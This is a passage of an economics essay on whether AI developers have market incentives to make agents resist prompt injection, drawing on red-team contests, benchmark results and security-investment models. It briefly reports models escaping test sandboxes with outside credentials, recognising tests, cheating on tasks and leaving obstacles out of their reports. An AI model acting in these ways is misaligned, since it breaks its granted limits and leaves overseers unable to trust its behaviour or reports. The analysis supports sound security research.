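Some of the main claims in recent system cards compare a model only with its predecessor. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reported results similar to or better than those of Opus 5 on every prompt injection test. OpenAI called GPT-6 Astra "significantly more robust" than GPT-5.6 Sol. Even if both claims are true, the importer still wouldn't know whether to choose Opus 5.5 or Astra.

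Buyers can compare developers only if the same tester runs the same attacks on every model. Gray Swan, an AI security company, does this, and Anthropic published some of Gray Swan's results in the card it released with Opus 5 in July. *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the card's figures for the chance that an attacker would succeed within 15 attempts, which were 2.0% for Opus 5, 16.5% for Meta's Muse Spark and 20.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Schneier, a security specialist, thinks prompt injection is impossible to prevent in general but that developers are getting much better at blocking it in specific cases.

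Google had the best results by December. Gray Swan found that attacks succeeded within 15 attempts 2.3% of the time against Gemini 4 Argon and 2.5% against Gemini 4 Carbon, with Anthropic's models close behind, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*. Gray Swan has since introduced version 2.0 of its prompt injection benchmark, so the July and December figures may not come from the same attacks. But Google had clearly improved since November 2025, when its Gemini 3 Pro was among the rivals to Opus 4.5 whose attack success rates ran as high as 92%, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. Which model is most secure may therefore change during the importer's contract.

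When one developer publishes security results, it can put pressure on the others to do the same. Sanford Grossman showed in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (1981) that if sellers can prove their quality at no cost, the best will do so, then the next best, until buyers assume that a silent seller has the worst product. This works only if buyers can compare the proofs. When each developer chooses its own test attacks, settings and scoring, even one whose model has weak security can publish a reassuring score.

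### What a 1% attack success rate means

The thief who sent a hundred emails, each with an independent 1% chance of working, had about a 63% chance of at least one success, because the chance that all of them would fail was 0.99^100, or about 37%. In general, the chance of at least one success in k independent attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k, where p is the chance that a single attempt succeeds.

In practice, attempts aren't independent. Gray Swan found that a single strong attack on Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7% of the time. The formula would predict success rates of 38% after ten attempts and 99% after 100, but the measured rates were 33.6% and 63%. GPT-5.6 Sol failed 3.1% of the time on a single attempt, which would give 38% over 15 independent attempts, but the measured rate was 20.0%. This is probably because some situations are much easier to attack than others. Once attacks have succeeded in the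 easy situations, the attacker is left repeating attempts in those where the model is strong.

Two agents that each fail 1% of attacks on average can therefore carry very different risks. Suppose a tester tries attacks in 100 situations. If an agent has a 1% chance of failing on each attempt in every situation, an attacker who makes 100 attempts in any one of them has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. If the agent always fails in one situation and never in the other 99, an attacker who picks a situation at random has only a 1% chance of succeeding, however many times he tries there. But an attacker who has found the weak situation succeeds every time, and can tell other attackers about it.

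The importer would learn most from how often attacks succeed over many attempts by an attacker who adapts, against an agent doing the same kind of work as its own. Even a low rate leaves some risk. Anthropic measured a 1% success rate for an attacker who combined several known techniques, and PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* described that rate as a meaningful risk and not a solved problem.

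### Independent tests and public contests

Gray Swan also runs contests in which members of the public win money by breaking AI models. These contests are closer to a real attack than a fixed set of prompts is, because participants learn from their failures. Kahn (2026) reported in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* that in the first contest, in September 2024, people broke models from Chinese developers within minutes. Models from OpenAI and Anthropic took many hours to break, but usually no more than about a day.

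In the 2025 contest, Zou, Lin and colleagues tested 22 agents in 44 realistic scenarios and received 1.8 million attacks. More than 60,000 of these, or about one in 30, made an agent break its rules, for example by giving out data without permission. In a talk, *Current State of AI Agent Security*, Andy Zou of Gray Swan reported that participants had successfully attacked every agent. He also reported that 15% to 50% of attacks written for one model worked on others, so an importer that changes developers may still be vulnerable to the same thief.

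In a later contest, an attack counted only if the agent also hid it from the user. This is closer to what a thief wants, because the importer's clerk might stop a payment that the agent mentioned. Gray Swan says 464 people made more than 272,000 attempts on 13 models in 41 scenarios over three weeks, for $40,000 in prizes. The paper on the results (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) has authors from Gray Swan, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the British and American governments' AI testing bodies. A contest in October 2026 offered $300,000, paid by Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and the start-up Reflection AI.

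By November, participants were finding most models hard to break. In a broader contest that month, the success rate per attempt ranged from 0.3% for OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% for Nvidia's open model Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, according to Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. Only 1,179 of the 4,508 participants broke anything. Nemotron's rate on the prompt injection benchmark was 94.3%, which counted any success within 15 attacks. A hurried buyer comparing the two reports could easily mistake this difference in counting for a difference between models.

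A low attack success rate in a contest may partly reflect who took part. Gray Swan's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, told Kahn that attacking agents takes more technical skill than fooling a chatbot, and that fewer people are able and willing to do it. A criminal gang may be more skilled than the contestants or have more money at stake.

Different testers can also rank the same models differently. Cisco tested 15 models with 30,090 single prompts and 1,456 longer conversations, according to SC Media's *Cisco study finds major frontier models susceptible to multi-turn prompt injection attacks*. On single prompts, 2.7% of attacks succeeded against GPT-5.4 and 3.6% against Claude Opus 4.6. In longer conversations the order reversed, with 24.7% succeeding against GPT-5.4 and 16.2% against Opus. Turning on reasoning mode halved the rate for xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast, from 88.3% to 43.5%. Some of the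 prompts tried to obtain hate speech or specialized advice, so the study measured how easily users could misuse the models as well as how easily outsiders could hijack them. Cisco, which sells security products that work outside the model, concluded that customers need that kind of protection.

Gray Swan has conflicts of interest too. It helps Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind test models before release, and it developed 12 of its tracker's 17 benchmarks with Nvidia. It says it pays for its public evaluations itself and controls the findings. Nvidia's model had the worst published result on prompt injection, which is some evidence that Gray Swan doesn't skew its results to please its partners.

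Independent tests also depend on access that developers can withdraw. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that because developers give access voluntarily, "you have to stay on their good side". Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* reported that some testers now get days instead of weeks before a release, and often share one connection that has a usage limit. Even independent testers can miss weaknesses in those conditions.

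### Why tests wear out

A test stops being informative when every good model gets nearly full marks. Claude Opus 5 resisted the attacks in all 129 of Anthropic's browser scenarios, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. A model that failed in 2.3% of such scenarios would still have about a 5% chance of a perfect score, so the result can't rule out a failure rate of 2%. If a rival also resisted every attack, the test couldn't show which model is more secure.

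Developers sometimes make such tests harder by removing the easy questions. OpenAI did this for GPT-5.2 with a test of whether users can talk a model into harmful answers, dropping examples that all its models had handled safely. This made the test better at distinguishing OpenAI's models from one another, but the scores are no longer comparable with those of anyone using the original version.

Training on a test is a bigger problem, because it raises the score without necessarily making the agent safer. Amin Karbasi, Cisco's chief AI scientist, told Axios that if every model scores 95% on a benchmark, developers may be training on it. In the lemons example, a passing agent was worth 96 when 10% of insecure agents passed the test. If insecure sellers train their agents on the test and 60% of them pass, only 60% of passing agents are secure. Buyers would then pay at most 84 for a passing agent,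 and the secure seller would withdraw again.

Gray Swan keeps its test questions private to stop developers from tuning their agents to them. But buyers then can't inspect the questions and have to trust Gray Swan. Adding new attacks also helps for a while, but someone has to pay to write them.

The newest models are also harder to evaluate because they sometimes recognize when they are being tested. Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, released in November, said they suspected a test more often than any other recent Claude model, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Anthropic acknowledged that this makes the models' behavior in real use harder to predict. OpenAI reported a similar increase in GPT-6.2 Astra, according to Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

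This matters most when testing whether an agent stays within the access it was given. Anthropic ran more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an isolated environment for running software, and most were impossible to complete without escaping it. Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 21% for Mythos 5.1 and 39% for Mythos 5. The improvement could be real, but a model that suspects it is being tested might also behave better than it would in the importer's accounts department. Suspicion probably distorts prompt injection results less, because the customer wants the model to notice planted instructions, whatever its reason for doing so.

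### Why reliability is easier to check

The importer can measure reliability itself. It has last quarter's 1,200 invoices and knows which payments were right. It can run two agents on copies of these records without giving either access to its bank account. An agent that gets 99% right should make about 12 mistakes, and one that gets 99.75% right should make about three. If the importer counts an agent with seven or more mistakes as the worse one, it will judge either agent correctly about 95% of the time.

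No comparable record exists for theft. If the yearly chance of theft were 2%, or 1% with a better agent, the importer would need centuries of its own records to see the difference. The bank with 1,000 agents could expect 20 thefts a year with the worse agent and 10 with the better one. If thefts were independent, the bank could identify the better agent about 90% of the time after a year with each. But a successful attack may spread quickly from one agent to the rest, and the bank would have to accept thefts during the trial.

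The importer could instead attack its own agent, but that would mostly test the importer's skill as an attacker. Willison (2026) discussed a public challenge to hack an AI assistant, in which about 6,000 attempts failed. He still advised against using such a system where an attack could do irreversible damage, because someone with a more sophisticated approach might succeed. Past results are a much better guide to reliability than to security, because attackers can change tactics after they fail, whereas reading one invoice correctly doesn't make the next one harder to read.

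In *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (1973), Michael Darby and Edi Karni used the term "credence qualities" for qualities that a customer can't judge even after a purchase, such as whether a car needed the repair a mechanic charged for. An agent's resistance to attack is close to a credence quality, because an importer that has never lost money can't tell whether its agent is secure or whether no thief has tried.

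Some reliability failures are also hard to see. Gray Swan measured how often agents cheated to complete ordinary tasks in 25 scenarios, and the rate ranged from 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. OpenAI also found that GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when they reported on their work. An importer that relied on the agent's own summary could miss such failures, so it would have to check results against its bank statements and suppliers' accounts. Checking is easy for invoices but much harder for a market analysis, because nobody has the correct answers to compare it with.

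Buyers can also write reliability into a contract. *Why enterprise AI buyers must demand proof before signing* (Sweeney, 2026) advised companies to record their current performance before launch, agree on written measures of success, and tie part of the supplier's payment to the results. Sweeney has an interest in such advice because she advises companies on adopting technology, but the importer could follow it with just a spreadsheet. A developer with the more reliable agent would gain from accepting those terms and could win customers within a quarter or two. The developer of a more secure agent might wait years for comparable proof, so the market will probably reward reliability sooner than security.

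### Certificates and audits

Buyers who can't judge security themselves can rely on someone who can. Many American companies already ask software suppliers for a SOC 2 report, in which an accounting firm gives its opinion on controls such as who can access customer data. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard, covers how an organization manages AI. Both are useful for checking that a developer handles the importer's records carefully, but neither measures how often an agent follows instructions in a malicious email.

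The supplier usually chooses and pays the auditor, which gives the auditor a reason to be lenient. Anderson described this problem in 2001. When vendors took over from governments in paying for security evaluations of computer products, they had a reason to look for the most lenient evaluator.

Weak certificates can attract untrustworthy companies. Benjamin Edelman found in *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications* (2009) that websites with a TRUSTe privacy seal were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as sites without one. Dubious sites had more to gain from the seal than sites with good reputations, and they could get it easily.

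Changing who chooses and pays the testers can make their results more reliable. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) describes an experiment on pollution audits in Gujarat, India. Factories there normally hired their own auditors. For some factories, the researchers instead assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were much less likely to pass a factory that broke the limits, and the factories then polluted less. The equivalent for AI would be a shared fund that assigned testers to models without giving developers a choice. Buyers have little reason to set one up on their own, since a bank that pays for a good test can't easily stop its rivals from using the result.

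An AI certificate would also go out of date quickly. Anthropic released Opus 5.5 two months after Opus 5, so a yearly audit could cover several models that customers no longer use. A useful certificate would have to name the model, the tools it could access and the safeguards in place, and the tester would have to repeat its attacks after each release. The importer could still make the certified agent less secure by connecting it to another mailbox. Laws and insurers can require such audits, which would change the incentive to pay for them.

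### Warranties

A developer could instead promise to pay when its agent fails. Such a warranty can signal quality if it costs more to offer for a bad product than for a good one. In the lemons example, suppose an agent that is never hijacked is worth 120 to a buyer, and a hijacking costs the buyer 400. If a secure agent has a 5% chance of being hijacked and an insecure one has a 15% chance, their expected losses are 20 and 60, so they are worth 100 and 60, as before.

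Suppose a seller offers to cover the whole loss. Either agent is then worth 120 to the buyer, who no longer bears the risk. The secure seller's cost rises from 85 to 105, and the insecure seller's from 50 to 110. At a price of 108, the secure seller makes 3 on each sale, and the insecure seller would lose 2 by copying the offer. Buyers can therefore infer from the offer which agent is secure, even if they don't understand prompt injection.

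Such warranties are hard to offer for prompt injection, though. An importer whose losses are fully covered has less reason to check unusual payments or limit what its agent can access. The developer could also blame a theft on the importer's settings or another company's tool. And many customers could suffer losses at once. With 10,000 customers, the secure seller would expect to pay 200,000 a year for 500 hijackings, but a single new attack that worked on every customer would cost it 4 million.

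A cap on payments would limit that danger but weaken the signal, because an insecure seller can afford a small promise as easily as a secure one. Partial coverage might still work if the customer bore the first part of each loss and the developer paid a large share of the rest. Developers already offer indemnities for copyright claims and service credits for downtime, but these don't show buyers which agent is more secure.

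### Reputation

Benjamin Klein and Keith Leffler argued in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance* (1981) that a seller will keep its promises if cheating would cost it more in future sales than it saves today. This incentive works best when customers buy often and notice problems quickly.

Suppose the importer brings the developer $300 of profit a month and would stay for two more years if nothing went wrong, for a total of $7,200. If the developer spent less on reliability, the importer would probably find the errors when it checked its accounts at the end of the quarter and leave, and the developer would lose much of that profit. If the developer instead spent less on security, and the importer's yearly chance of theft rose from 1% to 2%, one more importer in 100 would lose money that year. Even if every victim left, the developer would lose an average of $72 per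 importer, so it would still make more profit if it had saved more than that.

Customers could make reputation matter more by sharing records of thefts. Among 10,000 importers, the less secure agent would cause about 100 extra thefts a year, which would be obvious in a shared record. But a company that has lost money to a thief may not want to report it, and may not know whether the agent, a stolen password or an employee was to blame. Publicity alone may also have little effect, since few customers left OpenAI or Anthropic after the breaches of July 2026 became front-page news.

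## How much would a profit-seeking developer spend on security?

A profit-maximizing company will increase its security spending until another dollar saves it less than a dollar. This would be true even if buyers could see exactly how secure each agent was. How much the company spends depends on how quickly spending reduces the risk and how much of the loss the company would bear.

### The Gordon–Loeb model

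Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, turned this reasoning into what became a standard model of security spending. Their firm protects one asset, such as a customer list, against one kind of attack. If the firm spends nothing more on protection, an attack succeeds with probability v. L is the loss from a successful attack multiplied by the chance that anyone attacks, so the firm's expected loss is vL. If the firm spends z, an attack succeeds with the lower probability S(z, v), which Gordon and Loeb call the security breach probability function. The firm chooses z to maximize the fall in its expected loss minus the cost:

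[v − S(z, v)] × L − z

To find the best z, they had to assume a shape for S. One of the two they chose is

S(z, v) = v / (αz + 1)^β

where α and β measure how much protection a dollar buys. The best spend is then

z* = ((vβαL)^(1/(β+1)) − 1) / α

or nothing, if this comes out negative.

Suppose a developer tests new agents in a sandbox, and an agent is certain to try to break out during the year. The attempt would succeed half the time (v = 0.5), and an escape would cost the developer $10 million in investigations, legal bills and lost customers. Let α be 0.00001 per dollar and β be 1. The first $100,000 of extra protection cuts the chance of an escape from 50% to 25%, and the next $100,000 cuts it to 16.7%. The first dollar reduces the expected loss by about $50. After about $607,000, one more dollar reduces it by only a dollar, so the developer stops there, leaving a 7.1% chance of an escape.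 Another $100,000 would reduce the expected loss by only about $88,000.

The $607,000 is 12% of the $5 million the developer expected to lose if it spent nothing on security. Gordon and Loeb proved that for both shapes they studied, the best spend is less than 1/e, or about 37%, of the expected loss. When β is 1, as here, the maximum is 25%, and a firm reaches it only if its expected loss is $400,000.

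A developer's security budget is a poor guide to how safe it is, because a developer that spends little may have found a cheap defense or may have found none worth buying. If protection were ten times as productive (α = 0.0001), the developer in this example would spend only $214,000 and have a 2.2% risk. If protection were a tenth as productive, it would spend $1.24 million and still have a 22% risk. At a hundredth of the productivity, it would spend nothing, because even the first dollar spent would save less than a dollar.

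Gordon and Loeb's other function, S(z, v) = v^(αz+1), describes assets that become very expensive to protect when they are highly vulnerable. With L at $400,000 and α at 0.00001, the firm spends nothing if v is below about 0.1, because the asset is already fairly safe, or above about 0.7, because the money would barely reduce the risk. The second case could describe an agent that a persistent attacker can nearly always hijack. Its owner might do better to take away its access to the bank account than to pay for a slightly more resistant model.

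### How far the 37% ceiling holds

The Robert H. Smith School of Business (2007) summarized the model of its professors Gordon and Loeb as showing that a firm should generally spend only a small fraction of its expected loss on protection. This result assumes that each extra dollar reduces the risk by less than the one before, and that no amount of money removes the risk completely. It also assumes that the firm already has some security staff and tools, so it pays no large fixed cost to begin. Finally, it assumes that the firm makes a single decision, cares only about average outcomes, and faces attackers who don't change their methods in response. A firm especially averse to large losses would spend more.

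Gordon and Loeb left open whether the 37% ceiling applied to every breach function that met their basic conditions. Willemson, in *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment*, showed that it doesn't. Suppose a firm has an expected loss of $5 million from a threat and could eliminate the threat by spending the same amount. In Willemson's example, the firm does best to spend nearly half of that, which removes about three-quarters of the risk. Willemson got the same result after adjusting the function so that the risk never quite reaches zero, as Gordon and Loeb require. After dropping a technical condition about how smoothly the risk falls, Willemson found cases where the best spend was close to 100% of the expected loss.

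Willemson also pointed out that there is no reason to believe either of Gordon and Loeb's shapes matches any real threat. This matters for AI agents because nobody has published a curve relating a developer's spending to its agents' resistance to attack. The curve might not even be smooth, since one new kind of attack can undo years of work. A developer can't use 37% as a rule, but the model's logic doesn't depend on that number. A profit-maximizing firm compares the cost of protection with the losses it expects to bear itself.

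### Losses that fall on other people

Gordon and Loeb deliberately left out losses to anyone other than the company paying for security. Suppose that an escape would cost the developer $10 million, as before, and would also cost the companies that its agent breaks into $40 million. If the developer counted all $50 million, its best security budget would be about $1.48 million, which would leave a 3.2% risk of escape. The last $874,000 of that budget would save other companies about $1.56 million on average but would save the developer only $391,000, so a developer that considers only its own losses would stop at $607,000.

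In this example, the remaining risk is proportional to 1/√L. A developer that bears a fifth of the loss therefore leaves the risk √5, or about 2.2, times as high as would be best for everyone. If it bore half the loss, the risk would be about 1.4 times as high. The developer has an incentive to reduce outsiders' risk only because the same defenses protect its own money.

A firm may spend nothing on security when its own potential loss is small. With the same α, β and v, a firm that stands to lose $200,000 spends nothing. If outsiders would lose another $600,000, a budget of $100,000 would be worthwhile once their losses are counted, and it would halve the risk. These are the amounts from the leaked customer file, although the importer's chance of a leak was far lower than the 50% assumed here.

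The White House's Council of Economic Advisers warned in *The Cost of Malicious Cyber Activity to the U.S. Economy* (2018) that externalities from cyberattacks could lead private companies to invest less in security than would be best for society, even though each company acts rationally.

Externalities can also push companies to spend too much. If a thief looks for the easiest target, an importer that improves its defenses may send him to another importer, which then has to improve its own. But a thief who sends the same malicious invoice to thousands of companies isn't choosing among them. Attacks on AI agents can easily take this form, since an attack that works against a model may work against every company using it. Underspending therefore seems the greater danger.

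### One developer and many deployers

In Gordon and Loeb's model, the firm that pays for protection also suffers the loss. With a commercial AI agent, the developer pays to train the model, while the deployer loses money if a thief hijacks the agent. That training also protects every deployer at once. Gordon and Loeb acknowledged that their model doesn't cover the case where one investment protects several assets with related risks.

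Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models this arrangement. One developer sells access to its model to several deployers that compete with each other. Tsoy uses the example of travel agencies with an AI chatbot that might give customers unqualified legal advice about cancelling a booking. Safety, in Tsoy's sense, means fewer accidents of this kind, so it overlaps with both security and reliability. The developer and the deployers act in this order:

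1. The developer decides how much to invest in safety training.
2. The developer negotiates an access fee with each deployer separately.
3. Each deployer decides how much safety training to add for its own purposes.
4. The deployers compete by deciding how much to sell.

The developer chooses its investment knowing how it will affect the fees, and the deployers negotiate knowing how much training they will have to add.

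Only the deployers pay directly for accidents, through damaged reputations or penalties. Tsoy's justification is that it is hard to hold a developer responsible when it doesn't fully control how deployers adapt and use its model. The cost of accidents to a deployer, for each unit it sells, is

b / (k + n^ρ)^β

where n is the developer's investment in safety training and k is the deployer's own. Both are amounts of training data. The exponent ρ is between 0 and 1 because general training is less useful for the deployer's particular task than training on its own data. The sum k + n^ρ is the deployer's effective safety. β measures how quickly accidents become rarer as effective safety rises, and b is the cost that better training could remove. An untrained model counts as n = 1, so the developer pays for n − 1 units.

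Accidents raise a deployer's cost of serving each customer. The deployer loses A in profit for each unit increase in this cost, so accidents reduce its profit by bA / (k + n^ρ)^β. The deployer adds training until another unit of training would cost more than it saves. If the developer has already done some of the work, the deployer does less.

Bargaining over the fee gives the developer a reason to invest in security even though accidents cost it nothing. A deployer will pay for access only if it is better off with the model than without it. Tsoy assumes that the developer and the deployer split this gain according to their bargaining power, taking the other deployers' fees as given. If the developer has half the bargaining power and its training saves a deployer $1, that deployer's subscription fee rises by 50 cents. Developers charge nothing extra for resistance to prompt injection, but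 they may still earn money from it, because a more resistant model may support a higher price overall.

But the developer pays for the training before it negotiates, and by then the deployers have no reason to reimburse it. The developer therefore bears the whole cost of the training but gets only part of the benefit.

### What the missing reward costs

Suppose ten deployers each pay a subscription. The developer has half the bargaining power, ρ is 0.5, β is 1, and bA is 100. A unit of training costs 1 whether the developer or a deployer does it. Accidents cost each deployer 100 divided by its effective safety. A deployer will add training until its effective safety reaches 10, because beyond that point another unit would save it less than it costs.

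When the developer invests n, it adds √n to the effective safety of each of the ten deployers. At n = 6.25, another unit of investment adds 0.2 to each deployer's effective safety. This saves each deployer 0.2 units of its own training, or 2 units across all ten. The developer receives half of these savings through its fees, which only covers the unit's cost of 1, so it stops investing. The developer and deployers together would gain from further investment until n reached 25, where another unit would save the deployers a total of 1, equal to its cost.

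| | What the developer chooses | What would cost the industry least |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's investment (n) | 6.25 | 25 |
| Training each deployer adds (k) | 7.5 | 5 |
| Effective safety | 10 | 10 |
| Developer's cost | 5.25 | 24 |
| Ten deployers' cost | 75 | 50 |
| Total cost | 80.25 | 74 |

Customers are equally safe in both cases because the deployers make up the shortfall. But each of the ten deployers separately buys an extra 2.5 units of training, or 25 in total, to replace work that the developer could have done once for 18.75. The waste is 6.25, about 8% of the lowest possible cost.

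Tsoy describes this as a collective-action problem. The deployers would all be better off if they paid the developer to do more, but they don't reach that deal by negotiating fees separately. Each would also prefer that the others paid, since it benefits from the training either way. Joint projects can overcome this problem. The banks that spent months helping Anthropic design its data-retention system contributed staff time to something every customer could use, though that isn't the same as paying for a more secure model.

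Tsoy finds that the developer generally invests less if it charges by the token than if it charges a subscription, because a token fee raises a deployer's cost on each sale and makes it lose business to rivals. If the deployers' products are moderately close substitutes (0.5 on a scale from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical), each dollar of token fees reduces a deployer's profit by about $1.23. The two sides therefore settle on a lower fee, the developer gets a smaller share of the benefit, and its investment falls from 6.25 to about 4.1. Anthropic earns most of its revenue by charging for usage, so the token version is probably closer to its business than the subscription version.

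### When deployers can't make up the difference

Deployers can correct a chatbot's bad legal advice by training it on their own policies. Suppose instead that they can't add any safety training, and that they sell unrelated products, such as imported furniture and dental care, so they don't compete. All the other numbers stay the same. The developer now invests

n = (mφρβbA)^(1/(1+ρβ))

where m is the number of deployers and φ is the developer's bargaining power. This gives 250^(2/3), or about 39.7, and an effective safety of 6.3. The investment that would maximize the industry's total profit is 500^(2/3), or about 63, which gives an effective safety of 7.9. Accidents cost the deployers 26% more than they would at that level, and nobody makes up the difference. The developer does invest more than before, because its fees now depend on preventing accidents that the deployers can't prevent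 themselves.

Tsoy doesn't discuss prompt injection, so applying this second case to it is an inference. One reason to apply it is that resistance to prompt injection depends partly on how a developer trains its model, and an importer that rents a closed model has neither the data nor the skill to improve it. On the other hand, Tsoy assumes that accidents decline steadily as training data increases, which describes ordinary mistakes better than attackers who change their methods. Deployers can also protect themselves without training, using monitoring tools and limits on what an agent can do. Reality is probably somewhere between the two cases, with deployers able to make up some of the shortfall at a high price.

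A developer with many customers could end up in the second case even if its deployers can add training. With the numbers above, once there are more than 40 deployers, the developer earns enough from its combined fees to push effective safety past 10 by itself, and the deployers stop adding training. A larger customer base therefore makes everyone safer, but even with 100 deployers, effective safety reaches only 13.6, about a fifth below the 17.1 that would be best for the industry.

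Competition between deployers complicates the comparison. When a safer travel agency wins customers from a less safe one, the industry as a whole gains much less than the safer agency does, but each agency is still willing to pay for the advantage. If ten deployers sell moderately close substitutes and can't add training, the developer still provides an effective safety of 6.3 (keeping bA at 100). The level that maximizes the industry's profit is now only 5.0, so the developer exceeds it. But if we also count what the deployers' customers gain from lower prices and greater output, the best level is 7.8, and the developer underinvests.

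Competition has a similar effect on the deployers' own training. With the same ten deployers, each aims for an effective safety of 10. That is twice the level that would maximize the industry's profit and slightly above 9.7, the best level when customers' gains are also counted. Strong competition among deployers could therefore correct some of the underinvestment, if they can do the training.

### Harms the model doesn't count

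Tsoy's main measure of welfare adds all the companies' profits to the benefits their customers get from buying the products, but it doesn't subtract the harm that accidents do to customers. In the leaked customer file, this harm was three-quarters of the total loss.

Tsoy adds the harm from accidents in an appendix and finds that it can raise or lower investment in training. Counting the harm makes each accident more costly, which is a reason to invest more. But safer products are also cheaper to supply, so deployers sell more of them, and some accidents happen however good the training is. If training can't prevent most of the harm, the extra sales could do more damage than the extra training prevents.

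For harm that training can prevent, the effect is large. Suppose that deployers can't add training and don't compete, and that each preventable accident costs customers as much as it costs the deployer. The best level of effective safety then depends on whose interests count:

| Interests counted | Best effective safety | Accidents compared with the developer's choice of 6.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Developer and deployers | 7.9 | 21% fewer |
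| Also customers' gains from buying more at lower prices | 9.1 | 31% fewer |
| Also the harm accidents do to customers | 10.8 | 42% fewer |

Nearly two-thirds of the gap between 6.3 and 10.8 would remain even if the companies cooperated perfectly, because that part comes from benefits and harms to customers. Tsoy also considers rules that require a minimum level of safety.

Neither model covers catastrophic harm. Gordon and Loeb limited the size of the loss because a firm facing ruin wouldn't simply compare averages, and Tsoy considers only lower-impact errors. Some developers do spend money to prevent much worse outcomes. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies released models in 2025 with additional safeguards, after tests couldn't rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. Most victims of such a weapon would be strangers to the developer, and few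 deployers would pay a higher fee to protect them. The two economic models give little reason to expect a company that cares only about profit to spend this money, except to the extent that it fears lawsuits, regulation or public anger.

Tsoy's main model also has only one developer. Tsoy argues in an appendix that adding more developers would lower fees but leave investment unchanged, because having an alternative supplier affects how much a deployer pays in total but not how much more it would pay for a safer model. This argument assumes that switching is costly for deployers and that they have largely settled on a supplier before bargaining starts. Developers that compete for customers on quality could behave differently.

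Deployers in Tsoy's model also know exactly how safe the developer's AI is when they negotiate. If they didn't, the fee wouldn't rise with safety and the developer would have no reason to invest in it. The worked examples are probably optimistic for prompt injection, since buyers have so much trouble comparing agents' resistance to it. The examples also use numbers chosen to be easy to follow. To estimate an actual shortfall with the model, researchers would need to measure bargaining power and the value of a developer's training to its customers.

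### When the shortfall is small

The developer's share of the gain has a strong effect in both versions of the example with ten deployers. The last column assumes that the deployers don't compete.

| Developer's bargaining power | Total training cost if deployers can add training | Effective safety if they can't |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 88.1 | 5.0 |
| 50% | 80.3 | 6.3 |
| 75% | 75.6 | 7.2 |
| 100% | 74.0 | 7.9 |

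A developer that could keep the whole gain from better security would choose the level of investment that is best for the industry. Keeping the whole gain is more plausible with small customers than with large ones. A small importer pays the list price, while a company that provides a noticeable share of a developer's revenue can demand a discount. The developer may therefore get the smallest reward for protecting the large companies that have the most to lose from a hijacked agent. These companies could offset this by tying part of the fee to security, if they had a reliable way to measure it.

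Even when the developer has little bargaining power, safety suffers less if deployers can protect themselves cheaply. This is more likely for reliability than for security. The importer can correct the instructions that cause mistakes, but it can't easily teach the agent to recognize an unfamiliar attack.

Finally, the losses have to fall mainly on the companies that negotiate the price. The hijacked payment nearly meets this condition, because the importer loses almost all of the $40,000 and would pay something to avoid that. The importer bears only a quarter of the loss from the leaked customer file. If its risk followed the same curve as the developer's in the Gordon–Loeb example, and its share of the loss were large enough to justify any spending, it would accept twice the risk that would be best for everyone.

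## Does competition between developers raise or lower security?

Tsoy's main model has one developer, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Google compete for many of the same customers. Competition could lead a developer to release a more capable agent before its defenses are strong, or to make its agent harder to hijack than a rival's.

### Why software companies ship first

Anderson, in *Why Information Security is Hard*, blamed much insecure software on three features of the software market. A program is worth more to each user when more people use it. The first copy costs a great deal to make and later copies cost almost nothing, so a price war would push prices close to zero. Switching programs is expensive, so customers tend to stay. These features favor a few dominant companies and make it extremely important to enter a market early. Anderson called the resulting strategy "ship it on Tuesday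 and get it right by version 3" and considered it perfectly rational in many such markets.

Lock-in makes it costly for a developer to delay a release. Anderson cited a result from network economics that the total value of a company's customers equals the total cost of switching them all to a competitor. If 10,000 importers would each spend $12,000 on changing models, they are worth $120 million to their developer. If the developer postponed a release to fix a security flaw and lost 1,000 of those importers to a faster rival, it would lose $12 million.

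A dominant company also needs other companies to build on its product, and security measures can make that harder. Anderson used this to explain why Microsoft shipped Windows 95 and 98 with little security support, and why most applications bypassed the access controls in Windows NT. AI developers likewise want software firms to connect their products to agents, and an agent that asks permission at every step is harder to build on. In *Why the security monopoly model doesn't work for AI*, sarahbmyers cites Meredith Whittaker and Udbhav Tiwari's argument that limiting an agent's autonomy and access to data removes what makes it an agent.

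Getting it right by version 3 may also be impossible. Anderson imagined a program with a million bugs, each of which would take a tester a billion hours to find on average. An attacker who tests for 1,000 hours a year finds about one bug a year. A defender who tests for 10 million hours finds about 10,000 bugs, but there is only a 1% chance that the attacker's bug is among them. (Anderson gave 100,000 and 10%, which don't follow from his assumptions.) The defender does better if one repair fixes many bugs, or if the part of the program that enforces security is small enough to check thoroughly. Google's browser agent uses something like the second approach, with a separate model that checks its actions.

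Anderson's account fits consumer assistants better than business agents. ChatGPT has kept its early lead among consumers, even though people who ranked both ChatGPT and Claude tended to trust Claude more. An importer's accounts agent is hardly more useful when other importers use it too, and nearly half of the companies VentureBeat surveyed had replaced a model inside a working system within a year. OpenAI has also lost its early lead to Anthropic among businesses that use Ramp.

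### A model of a race

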